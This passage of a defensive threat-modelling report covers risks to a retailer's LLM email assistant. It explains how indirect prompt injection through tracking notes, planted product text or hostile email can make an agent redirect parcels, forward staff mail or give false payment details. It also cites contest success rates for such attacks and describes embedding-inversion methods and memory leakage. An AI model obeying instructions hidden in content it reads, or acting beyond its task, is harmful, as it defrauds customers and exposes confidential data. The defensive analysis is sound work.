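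The retailer can apply this advice to everything it puts in the context. When the model answers someone, the software shouldn't give it anything that would be harmful for that person to read. Internal policies can stay in the context if the retailer could tolerate customers knowing them.

### Fetching a document for the wrong person

Suppose the retailer gives its staff a similar assistant connected to the company's shared drive. The software that prepares the files for searching often runs under an account that can open everything, including salary letters. Unless the software also copies each file's permissions and the search applies them, an employee who asks about holiday pay may receive an answer based on a colleague's letter. This can happen without a break-in, and the employee may not realise that the information was restricted.

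Telling the model not to reveal other people's salaries is a weak remedy, because the salary letter is already in the model's context. The search should exclude files that the employee can't open before it ranks the results. It should also use current permissions. If somebody moves from personnel to the warehouse and the search copies permissions only once a month, that person could keep access to salary letters for weeks.

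### Recovering text from embeddings

The retrieval store may also hold embeddings, which represent each text as numbers. In an embedding inversion attack, the attacker turns these numbers back into words. A company that doesn't know this is possible might keep the embeddings after deleting the original documents.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested it on two commercial embedding models and an older open one in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They assumed the attacker had stolen some embeddings, knew which model had produced them, and could submit text to that model. They first trained an attack on 8.8 million short web passages. Given a stolen embedding, the attack guesses the text, calculates the embedding of its guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess, up to five times. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered word for word, ignoring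 capital letters.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, the older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which is within reach of a determined thief. But each text was only 60 to 80 characters long, roughly one sentence. The health-related texts were questions to a chatbot, not medical records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack got names or numbers right, so a recovered complaint about a late table delivery might have the wrong order number.

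*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no advance training and no stolen pairs of text and embedding. It uses an existing language model to propose sentences. All the attacks the paper compares still require either some of those pairs or access to the embedding model, and anyone who can pay for a commercial embedding service has that access.

Adding random noise to the embeddings makes inversion harder, though too much noise will also make the search less accurate. Another proposed defence multiplies every embedding v by a secret number c. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. For any positive c,

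cv / ‖cv‖ = v / ‖v‖

so the secret number disappears.

Many retrieval stores keep the original text beside the embeddings because the model has to read it, so a thief who copied such a store wouldn't need to invert the embeddings to recover the text. Inversion matters most when a company treats embeddings as anonymous and protects them less, for example by sending them to an analytics supplier or keeping them after a customer has asked for deletion. The simplest rule is to protect an embedding as carefully as the text it came from.

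### Planted documents

An attacker may also want to add content to the retrieval store. Invicti notes that an injection there persists after a conversation ends and affects every later interaction that reads it. False payment details planted in a product description could therefore reach every customer who asks how to pay.

The search will select the planted text only if it resembles the questions people ask. An attacker who knows what the retailer sells can easily write such text, and people may overlook it. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* reports that the security company Forcepoint catalogued ten hidden-instruction payloads in real use in April 2026. Some used text in web pages or PDFs that a model could read but people could not see.

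Staff can delete a planted document far more easily than they could remove a backdoor from a model, but they have to find it first. The software should record which documents it used for each answer, and who added or last changed them. With that record, staff could trace the document from a single complaint about a strange bank account and identify the other customers who received the same details.

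### What people type and upload

Employees can also disclose data by entering it into an AI service. Someone in the retailer's purchasing department might paste a confidential supplier contract into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. If the retailer has not approved the service, it has no agreement governing how long the provider keeps the text, whether the provider trains on it or who else can see it.

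Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's category of sensitive information disclosure typically involves a system exposing confidential data that users entered by accident. The category came second in both the practitioners' vote and the incident data. But Invicti reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which would rarely include an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how often employees disclose data this way. Employers can't easily count these disclosures either, because company records don't show what employees do with personal accounts on personal phones.

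The evidence is better on what can happen to the information afterwards. Some assistants have a memory, which stores details from one conversation for use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces a help page in which OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save details without being asked, but that it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user requests it.

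*FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini would disclose stored details in emails to third parties when the conversation hadn't mentioned those details. Gemini disclosed 59 of the stored attributes, or 71%, at least once. These included home addresses, family members' names and health information, though Gemini disclosed only 10% of the attributes classed as identifiers. The overall leakage rate was lower, at 31.9%, because the 71% includes every attribute disclosed in even one email. The test, which the paper presents as a proof of concept, covers one assistant performing one kind of task.

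An approved service reduces these dangers if its contract limits storage and training and the retailer can switch the memory off. It must also be useful enough for people to choose it. A ban without an alternative may move the contract summaries to personal phones, where the retailer is even less likely to notice them.

### Leaks that don't need an attacker

Extraction, membership inference and embedding inversion are deliberate attacks, but data can also leak through ordinary use, as the salary letter and the Gemini emails did. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes another such leak, in which a company fine-tunes one model on data from several departments. The model's weights don't preserve the file system's access rules, so an employee who may see only one department's files can get information from the others through the model, deliberately or by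 accident.

The company therefore has to decide, before training, who may see the data. It can fine-tune a separate model for each group, or restrict the model to people who may read everything it was trained on. It can also leave confidential files out of training and supply them through retrieval, where software can check the user's permissions for each question.

Fine-tuning can make a model less discreet even when the training data looks harmless. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be proactively helpful became much worse at judging when to share personal information. A model fine-tuned on emotional-support conversations stopped respecting boundaries in unrelated settings. The features the models needed for their main tasks stayed intact, so a company that checked only answer quality could easily miss the change.

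Controls aimed at attackers do little to prevent such leaks. A filter for injected instructions won't normally block an employee's question about holiday pay, and a limit on the number of queries won't help if the first answer contains a colleague's salary. The retailer can find many of these problems by logging in as different employees and customers and asking ordinary questions.

Good access rules also limit what an attacker can reach, so the retailer should usually fix its access rules first. But good rules would not have stopped EchoLeak, which needed only files the employee was entitled to open, so the retailer also needs controls on who can influence an answer and where the answer can send data.

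## What threatens users and the systems a model can act on?

The last part of the furniture retailer's inventory covers the people who use the email assistant and the systems it can change. A user can be the victim of an attack, such as a customer who receives false payment details. A user can also deliver an attack unknowingly, by forwarding a courier's message that contains hidden instructions, or attack deliberately, by inventing a broken table leg to get a refund.

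The same person can trigger an attack and work for the company it harms. In the EchoLeak attack, an employee would have triggered the theft of their own company's data by asking Copilot an ordinary question.

The retailer needs different controls for each role. Checking who sent an email stops some impostors, but it doesn't help when an honest customer forwards a hostile message. Zhang and colleagues point out that email from a hijacked account passes technical checks on the sender. So a thief who took over a customer's mailbox could still see that customer's orders through the assistant, though the restricted lookup tool would protect other customers' orders.

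### How hidden text reaches a tool

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the context and writes either a reply or a tool request, which is a short text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. Ordinary software recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and writes the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or the software stops it.

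Suppose a customer asks where the table she ordered is, and the model requests the courier's tracking notes. Somebody with access to those notes has added an instruction for whoever handles the order to send it to a different address. The software puts the notes into the context, so the instruction affects the probability of every token the model writes next. If it makes an address change the most likely next step, the model will probably request one. The tool, which runs under the retailer's own account, then makes the change.

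This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never logged in to the retailer's systems, and the customer did nothing wrong. The attack worked only because the software fetched the notes, the model followed the attacker's instruction, and the tool accepted the new address. A tool that refused to redirect parcels after dispatch would have stopped the theft even if the model had followed the instruction.

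### Why filtering has not removed it

A filter that blocks incoming text containing instructions would also block legitimate email to a furniture shop. Customers ask the shop to change an address, cancel an order or resend an invoice, and the assistant exists to act on those requests. The filter would have to determine whether senders are entitled to what they request, which the wording often doesn't show.

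Even a good filter raises many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 daily emails are hostile, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will stop 19 attacks and miss one, but it will also flag about 100 emails from honest customers. More than four in five flagged emails will be harmless, and the employee who reviews them may soon start approving them without much thought.

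Attackers can also put instructions in places a text filter doesn't scan. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the database software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that they can now hide them in images, audio and documents. Filtering also doesn't fix the underlying cause, which is that the model processes instructions and data in one stream. In the same article, Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's generative AI project, calls prompt injection unavoidable and says attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them.

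A filter that stops 19 out of 20 attacks is still useful, but OWASP advises developers to assume that some will get through, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### How often the attacks succeed

A public contest provides some of the best evidence on how often indirect prompt injection succeeds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and operating a computer. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

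These are rates per attempt, and the average participant made 586 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90% chance of getting through at the 8.5% rate, and 460 at the 0.5% rate. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others. But an attacker who can send email automatically may find it easy to send 460 messages.

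The study also identified general strategies that succeeded across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models, so an attacker could develop a method on one model and try it on another. However, the researchers published 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but not against any of the closed models.

*INFUSE* (2026), a test of indirect injection published in October, found higher rates. Across 21,532 runs without added defences, attacks compromised the agent on average 19.6% of the time when another model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when the researchers used a simpler automatic check. The test included older and smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so its average is weak evidence about the best current ones. Attacks also lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on its proper work, as judged by a model, from 77.5% to 62.6%, so an injection can disrupt a customer's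 request as well as cause a harmful action.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring contest that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several major developers. The contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, so newer results should appear often. Its scenarios included stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

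When a supplier quotes a success rate, the retailer should ask how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attackers could adapt after a failure, and whether the test used tools like the retailer's.

### When the user is the attacker

A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, often by making a request look unlike those its developers trained it to refuse. An attacker might present the request as fiction, spread it over several messages or let a program try thousands of small variations. The researchers who extracted famous books from commercial models used such variations.

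A single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the two differ mainly in their target. Prompt injection overrides the deployer's instructions, as when a customer talks the retailer's assistant into exceeding its refund limit. If the customer gets it to write a threatening letter, that is a jailbreak, because it overcomes a restriction on what the model may produce. NIST would class this as misuse.

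NIST's misuse class includes harm to people who have nothing to do with the retailer. For example, someone could use the assistant to write fraudulent messages and send them to strangers from another account. A criminal is unlikely to use a furniture shop's assistant for this, because there are easier ways to get convincing text. Zhang and colleagues give OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 mini as $0.75 per million input tokens, and note that people can run open-weight models without an account or any records held by a provider. The retailer should list misuse, but its most likely loss is embarrassment from a published screenshot.

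If the assistant accepts photographs as proof of damage, a dishonest customer may be able to make a false claim without tricking the model, by submitting an AI-generated picture of a cracked table top. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, so having an employee check every photograph would be a weak safeguard. The retailer could ask for the damaged part back before it pays an expensive claim.

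### Excessive agency

An attacker who misleads a model can do only what the model's tools allow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes excessive agency mainly to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The email tool gave the retailer's assistant all three.

The assistant's first version could only draft replies, which an employee read and sent. If a stranger's hidden instruction made the assistant include another customer's order in a draft, the details would leak only if the employee missed them. Then the retailer connected a ready-made email tool so that the assistant could answer at night.

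| Cause | What the ready-made tool allowed | What the task required |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Reply, forward, delete, attach files and set forwarding rules | Reply to the email that the customer sent |
| Permissions | Read every staff mailbox and send from any of them | Read and send from the customer service address |
| Autonomy | Send every message immediately | Send routine replies and hold unusual ones for a person |

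With the full tool, a hostile email arriving overnight could make the assistant forward the finance director's correspondence to a stranger before anyone came to work. Each cause has its own remedy. Removing the forwarding functions closes the simplest way to send the correspondence out, limiting the account to one mailbox keeps the correspondence out of reach, and holding unusual messages gives an employee a chance to notice the attack.

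Approval takes the most staff time of these remedies. An employee who spent 20 seconds checking each of 1,000 replies a day would need more than five and a half hours, and would probably become less careful as the day went on. The retailer should therefore narrow the functions and permissions first, because those limits apply to every message with almost no extra work per message. It can then require approval only for replies that contain bank details or go to a new address.

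Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restriction. He argues in the ReversingLabs article that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency" directed at the right thing. He also doubts that people can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on every run. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and preventing them from recurring.

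Maccherone has a good point about approval in advance, but a restricted tool doesn't depend on it. The refund tool can reject any refund over €50, even if nobody predicted what would lead the model to attempt one. In the same article, Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth argues that software can enforce a model's permissions exactly, even though the model's behaviour is probabilistic. Quick detection is also less useful when the damage is immediate, since the retailer can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address once a stranger has read it. An assistant that answers questions about tables doesn't need the broad powers that a software-repair assistant may well need.

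### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

The assistant might tell a customer that an indoor table can stand outside all winter. If the table warps, the retailer has to apologise and refund the customer. Most people would call this a quality problem.

OWASP includes misinformation in its list of security risks. Infosecurity Magazine describes this as wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. According to Invicti, the 2025 edition mostly described the risk as users trusting fluent answers too much. That description became too narrow once companies began using models' output to operate tools, write production code and authorise actions.

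Invicti gives the example of an assistant that checks a company's code and reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist. An engineer could spend three hours investigating it. If the assistant had permission to change the live system, it might try to fix the nonexistent flaw and break code that worked. At the retailer, the assistant could decide that a delayed table was lost, refund the customer and order a second one while the first was still on its way.

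The case for treating this as a quality problem is fairly strong. Nobody has attacked anything, and the remedies, such as better source documents and more testing, are the usual ways to improve accuracy. Calling every error a security matter could also distract security staff from deliberate attacks.

A quality problem becomes a vulnerability when the error is predictable, because somebody can then exploit it. If a customer service assistant treats a parcel as lost whenever the tracking page is blank, a customer who discovers this can choose a courier whose page is often blank. A coding assistant might recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who noticed the invented name could publish malicious code under it.

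The retailer can sort the model's errors by their consequences. The people who maintain the product information can handle a wrong statement about varnish, but an error that triggers a refund, an order or a change of address belongs in the threat inventory, whoever caused it. OWASP recommends basing output on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. For example, the refund tool could check the courier's record before refunding a parcel that the model reports as lost.

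### Running up the bill

An attacker can also harm the retailer by making the assistant use too much computation, which OWASP calls unbounded consumption. This can make the service unavailable to other people, run up a large bill, or let a competitor send enough queries to copy the model. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 edition shifts the emphasis from overloading a service to requests that cost the attacker almost nothing but make the victim pay for a great deal of computation.

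Agents increase the imbalance. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations", including repeated calls to the model and retries of failed steps.

The cost can grow faster than the number of steps, because the model reads the whole context again at each one. If the context starts with c tokens and each step adds d more, then after n steps the model has read

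n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2 tokens

The following illustrative calculation assumes that the context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. It uses the price of $2.50 per million input tokens that Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5.4, and ignores the cost of output and any discount for rereading the same text.

| Email | Steps | Tokens read | Cost of one email | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
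| Ordinary question | 4 | 32,000 | $0.08 | $80 |
| Request that keeps the assistant searching | 100 | 10.4 million | $26 | $26,000 |
| The same request with a limit of 10 steps | 10 | 140,000 | $0.35 | $350 |

The attacker takes 25 times as many steps as an ordinary customer but costs the retailer 325 times as much. The attacker pays almost nothing to send the emails. Limiting the number of emails from each address wouldn't help much, because the attacker can use many addresses and even one email is expensive for the retailer. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, timeouts, and an automatic cut-off when consumption looks abnormal.

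The same controls help even without an attack. An assistant that keeps retrying a broken order lookup can use up the month's budget over a weekend, and customers may then get no replies on Monday.

### Component or actor

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, OWASP's list for language model applications covers models that work as components inside other software, while the agentic list covers models that can use tools, keep memory between sessions and set off further consequences. OWASP says that neither list is complete without the other. In the language model list, the entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list.

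The retailer's assistant was a component while it wrote drafts for employees to send, and it became an actor when it began sending email and issuing refunds. Its threat inventory should have changed that day, even if the model and system prompt stayed the same.

The line is harder to draw in practice. If an employee sends every draft without reading it, the assistant is in effect acting on its own. Even when a model only sorts email into folders, a customer may never get an answer if it files their complaint as spam. The retailer should judge each model by what happens after it produces its output, and use both lists when unsure.

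Zhang and colleagues describe a similar progression in attacks, from direct prompt injection and jailbreaks to attacks on single agents and then on groups of agents. The stages overlap, and one incident can involve several of them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its own AI tools while breaking in. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes the theft in detail, based on the report Binance published five days later.

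The campaign began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers knew the engineer's role and who the engineer's colleagues were.

In September the hackers approached a second engineer through a genuine recruitment site, posing as a company that was hiring. After two interviews, they asked him to download an assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malicious software that ran during installation and let the hackers send commands to the machine.

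On 20 October they used this computer and an internal AI tool to compromise the machines of two more people, the wallet engineer from June and another wallet developer. On the first machine they found a credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the credential from the second machine to run a script against the wallets. In four minutes, five wallets sent out 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency. Transfers of other currencies continued for almost four hours, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance got about $2.85 billion frozen and said it would repay its customers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

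Commentators disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. Constantin later gives it a smaller role, writing that the hackers used it to reach two developers' computers, then reached the wallets with a stolen credential and a script.

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, also gives the tool a limited role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the victim's AI the only new element in the attack. The other steps used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission, and "none of it required a model". But he thinks the incident raises the neglected question of what hackers can do with the AI tools that companies already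 use.

Binance's management has since put more emphasis on the possible role of AI tools in the theft. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that co-chief executive He Yi said the company had loosened some employees' permissions as it expanded its use of AI that year. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), relaying Yahoo Finance, says she linked the theft more directly to broad access granted for internal AI tools, but only as a possibility. Binance had not established the final technical cause.

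Other explanations confuse different uses of AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who write software by describing it to a model. The engineer in June was looking for an AI coding tool, but a malicious advertisement for any other program could have done the same damage. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). But none of the reported steps depended on the attackers using AI.

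Segal's account fits the published evidence best. The AI tool was one of many steps in the attack, and a hacker with control of an engineer's computer might have found another way to reach colleagues. Still, Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls afterwards, which suggests that it had more access than it should have. The published accounts don't explain how the hackers operated the tool. The hackers may have misled the model with an injected instruction or given it orders from the engineer's account.

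The difference matters for an inventory because a filter for hostile instructions cannot be expected to stop a thief who gives the tool ordinary commands from an employee's computer. The retailer's staff assistant faces the same threat on a smaller scale, and the entry could read "Someone who controls an employee's computer uses our assistant to reach a colleague's files or machine". The retailer can reduce the damage by limiting the assistant to what that employee may already do and requiring a separate confirmation before it changes anything on someone else's machine.

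## How are the threats to one particular system found?

Staff at the furniture retailer find threats specific to their system by examining it themselves. Catalogues and news reports won't show, for example, that the retailer's courier can write text that reaches the address tool. Threat modelling gives staff an order in which to examine the system. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues list the four questions that threat modellers ask: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The answers to "what can go wrong?" become the threat inventory, but people can't answer that question until they agree on what they are building.

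Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a meeting of at least two hours, and warns that the first hour is usually spent understanding the system. It also recommends inviting people with different jobs. The retailer might bring together the engineer who built the assistant, the person who looks after the order database and someone from customer service who knows what customers write.

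### Drawing the data flows

The group starts with a data flow diagram, a simple drawing of how information moves through the system. It has four kinds of element.

| Element | What it represents | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A person or organisation outside the system | Customers, the courier, the furniture manufacturer |
| Process | Software that does something with data | The software that assembles the context, the rented model, the tools |
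| Data store | A place where data stays | Order records, product and policy files, past emails, logs |
| Data flow | Data moving between two elements | A customer's email entering the context; the model's request to the refund tool |

The diagram should show the system as it really runs. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* cautions against working from the simplified version in design documents. The retailer's documents might omit the log where the software saves a copy of every context. Anyone who could read that log would see customers' order details without tricking the assistant.

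The group also lists the assets, which are the things worth protecting. These include order records, refund money and, less obviously, customers' trust in the payment details they receive. Microsoft observes that teams often protect abstract assets like this trust too little.

### Marking the trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line on the diagram between areas that deserve different levels of trust. Data that crosses the line may need checking. An email from a customer, for example, crosses from the public internet into the retailer's software.

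*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) drew eight boundaries in its model of a healthcare assistant, around areas such as the user, the healthcare platform and the interaction with the language model. It treated every flow across a boundary as a possible route of attack and assumed flows within a boundary were secure.

That assumption is dangerous inside a model's context. Once the software places a stranger's email beside the system prompt, no line on the diagram separates them, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. The retailer should mark a separate crossing for each source that enters the context, including emails, product descriptions, reviews and tracking notes.

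It needs another boundary where output leaves the model. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, points out that an attacker who can influence a model can use its tools as if they were directly available. With a boundary between the model and the refund tool, the engineer has to ask what the tool would do if the request came from a stranger.

### Questioning each element with STRIDE

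The group then goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong at each element. Many groups use STRIDE, an acronym for six categories of threat defined in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, matches each category to the security property it violates. He reports that the teams used to brainstorm, and that using some structure worked much better.

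| Category | Meaning | Property violated | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Can a stranger write as a customer? |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | Can an outsider alter a product description? |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | Can a customer deny requesting a new delivery address? |
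| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone not entitled to it | Confidentiality | Can a reply contain another customer's order? |
| Denial of service | Making the system slow or unavailable | Availability | Can one email use up the day's computing budget? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | Can an email trigger a refund its sender couldn't approve? |

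Some questions make no sense for some elements. In the version that Verreydt and colleagues reproduce, the group asks about spoofing and repudiation for external entities, and about all six categories for processes. For flows and stores it asks about tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A diagram with E external entities, P processes, F flows and S stores therefore produces

2E + 6P + 3(F + S) questions

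STRIDE covers many threats to generative AI. Poisoning counts as tampering, and extracting private training data counts as information disclosure. Repudiation is also a useful category here, because the assistant issues every refund under the retailer's own account. Without a record of what the model read, nobody can establish whether a customer's request, a courier's note or the model's own mistake caused a particular refund.

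Prompt injection fits the categories less neatly. *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) classes it as elevation of privilege, because the attacker uses a prompt to gain access they shouldn't have. This is reasonable, but it only helps someone who already knows that a model may follow instructions in an email. An engineer who thinks of emails as data could check the login page and the database permissions and wrongly conclude that nobody can elevate their privileges.

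STRIDE is weakest at finding threats in which everyone stays within their permissions. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that an indoor table can stand outside all winter, nobody has impersonated anyone or altered any data. If a customer gets the assistant to write a threatening letter, both were allowed to exchange messages. STRIDE only partly covers excessive agency. The group may notice that an attacker could misuse the email tool, but no category prompts them to ask why the tool can forward staff mail at all.

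Researchers have tried to adapt STRIDE's six categories to AI. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI agents, and *LLM in the Middle* (2025) reinterprets all six categories for language models and links them to OWASP's list. Microsoft says that STRIDE doesn't replace thinking like an attacker. It advises people to write down their security assumptions, such as that cloud services are inherently trustworthy, and consider what happens if each is false.

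### Two methods made for AI

With ADMIn, the group starts from a standard diagram of AI software development, removes the steps its software doesn't use and adds any that are missing. It then goes through the steps in order and records which attacks on the data, the model or the input apply. The group can also relate the attacks to STRIDE if it needs more detail.

Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of two products, an app that identifies New Zealand species from photographs and a program that detects potholes. Neither product accepted text prompts, so the trials couldn't show whether the method helps find prompt injection. The pothole detector's developers dismissed the threat of data interception because they trusted their cloud provider's security, an assumption that Microsoft tells people to question.

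*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that carries out more of the process in software. The process has seven steps, from choosing a security goal to estimating possible losses. Users draw their system with 72 ready-made symbols for components such as training data and models. The tool then looks up threats to each component in catalogues, including ATLAS, and users decide which apply.

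To test the tool, four experts modelled a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people with no stated knowledge of cyber security then modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found all the relevant threats. This is encouraging, but the tool's list of 96 threats already contained all 44, so the participants had to recognise the right threats, which is easier than thinking of them. They still had to discard irrelevant suggestions.

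In a second trial, closer to the retailer's situation, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from customer records and case files. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal, and the tool narrowed ten assets to four. The architect then set aside the case files because they came from an outside service and weren't directly critical to the company. The final three threats were customer data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data appearing in the output, and theft from the customer database.

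None of these describes an instruction hidden in a case file, although such an instruction could cause the leak that the firm most wanted to prevent. The group had filtered by value and so overlooked a source that an outsider might control. The retailer could easily make the same mistake with tracking notes, which have almost no value in themselves.

### Three methods applied to a real business system

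Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested how much such methods find in a small company. A literature search in June 2025 returned 337 papers. Screening the titles and abstracts left 137, and reading the full texts left eight. The researchers chose three methods to apply: ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI, and a framework that combines STRIDE with known attacks on machine learning and is meant for AI that companies rent as a service.

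The company's system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each client. It has ten processes, three of them assisted by a language model, along with seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. Applying STRIDE to the whole system would mean asking 166 questions. The researchers focused on four processes that they treated as aided by generative AI, and on the data entering and leaving them.

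They then checked the results against OWASP's 2025 list. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings didn't apply to this system, which left nine categories.

| OWASP category, 2025 | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
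| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| **Total out of nine** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

Using all three methods would still have covered only four categories, because they miss the same kinds of threats. They are fairly good at finding attacks that enter through data or input, but poor at finding threats that arise after the model has produced its output.

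The supply chain result is striking because the system visibly depended on other companies, running on Microsoft's platform and calling OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. Yet none of the methods offered explicit entries for things such as outside software libraries. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) addresses this gap with a step in which defenders ask what an attacker could gain through third-party components.

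The scoring may partly explain why the framework did not identify prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched threats to OWASP's categories conservatively and left out unclear cases. The framework does list evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates input to change a model's behaviour, and these are closely related to prompt injection.

Seven members of the company's development team also rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven questions, and every method scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to its ticketing system. But the developers had only read a report about the methods, not used them, so their ratings of the effort required are predictions.

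The study covers one system, and the same methods might have found different threats in another. It also counts categories, so a method gets credit for naming unbounded consumption whether or not an attacker could run up the system's costs. The 2026 edition of the list has since moved excessive agency from sixth place to third, which if anything makes that gap more serious for a company whose assistant can take actions.

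The retailer's group can compensate with little effort by reading OWASP's current list after working through the diagram and asking about each category that has no entry yet. All ten categories apply to the email assistant because it uses retrieval.

### The email assistant, worked through

Tracking notes, for example, flow from the courier into the model's context. By asking about tampering, the group finds that altered notes could lead the model to misuse the address tool, which accepts changes even after dispatch, so the asset at risk is the furniture.

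Microsoft recommends recording, for each threat, who acts, what must already be true, what they do and who is harmed. The entry might read "A courier employee who can edit tracking notes adds an instruction that makes the assistant redirect a dispatched table, and the customer doesn't receive it". The group works through the other flows in the same way. For replies that staff view on a web page, it considers research listed on Microsoft's *AI and agents* page showing that prompt injection in software for building agents can let an attacker run code.

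| | Threat | Entry point | Asset | Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger makes the assistant disclose another customer's order | Incoming email | Order records | Privacy breach | EchoLeak demonstrated a similar theft through Copilot |
| 2 | Planted text makes the assistant give false payment details | Product description | Customers' money | Customers pay a thief | Forcepoint catalogued hidden instructions in real use |
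| 3 | A courier's note makes the assistant redirect a parcel | Tracking notes | Furniture in transit | Lost goods | Indirect injection succeeded against all 13 models in a public contest |
| 4 | A hostile email makes the assistant forward staff mail | Incoming email | Staff mailboxes | Confidential letters leak | In 2024 an email made Copilot collect information from a user's inbox |
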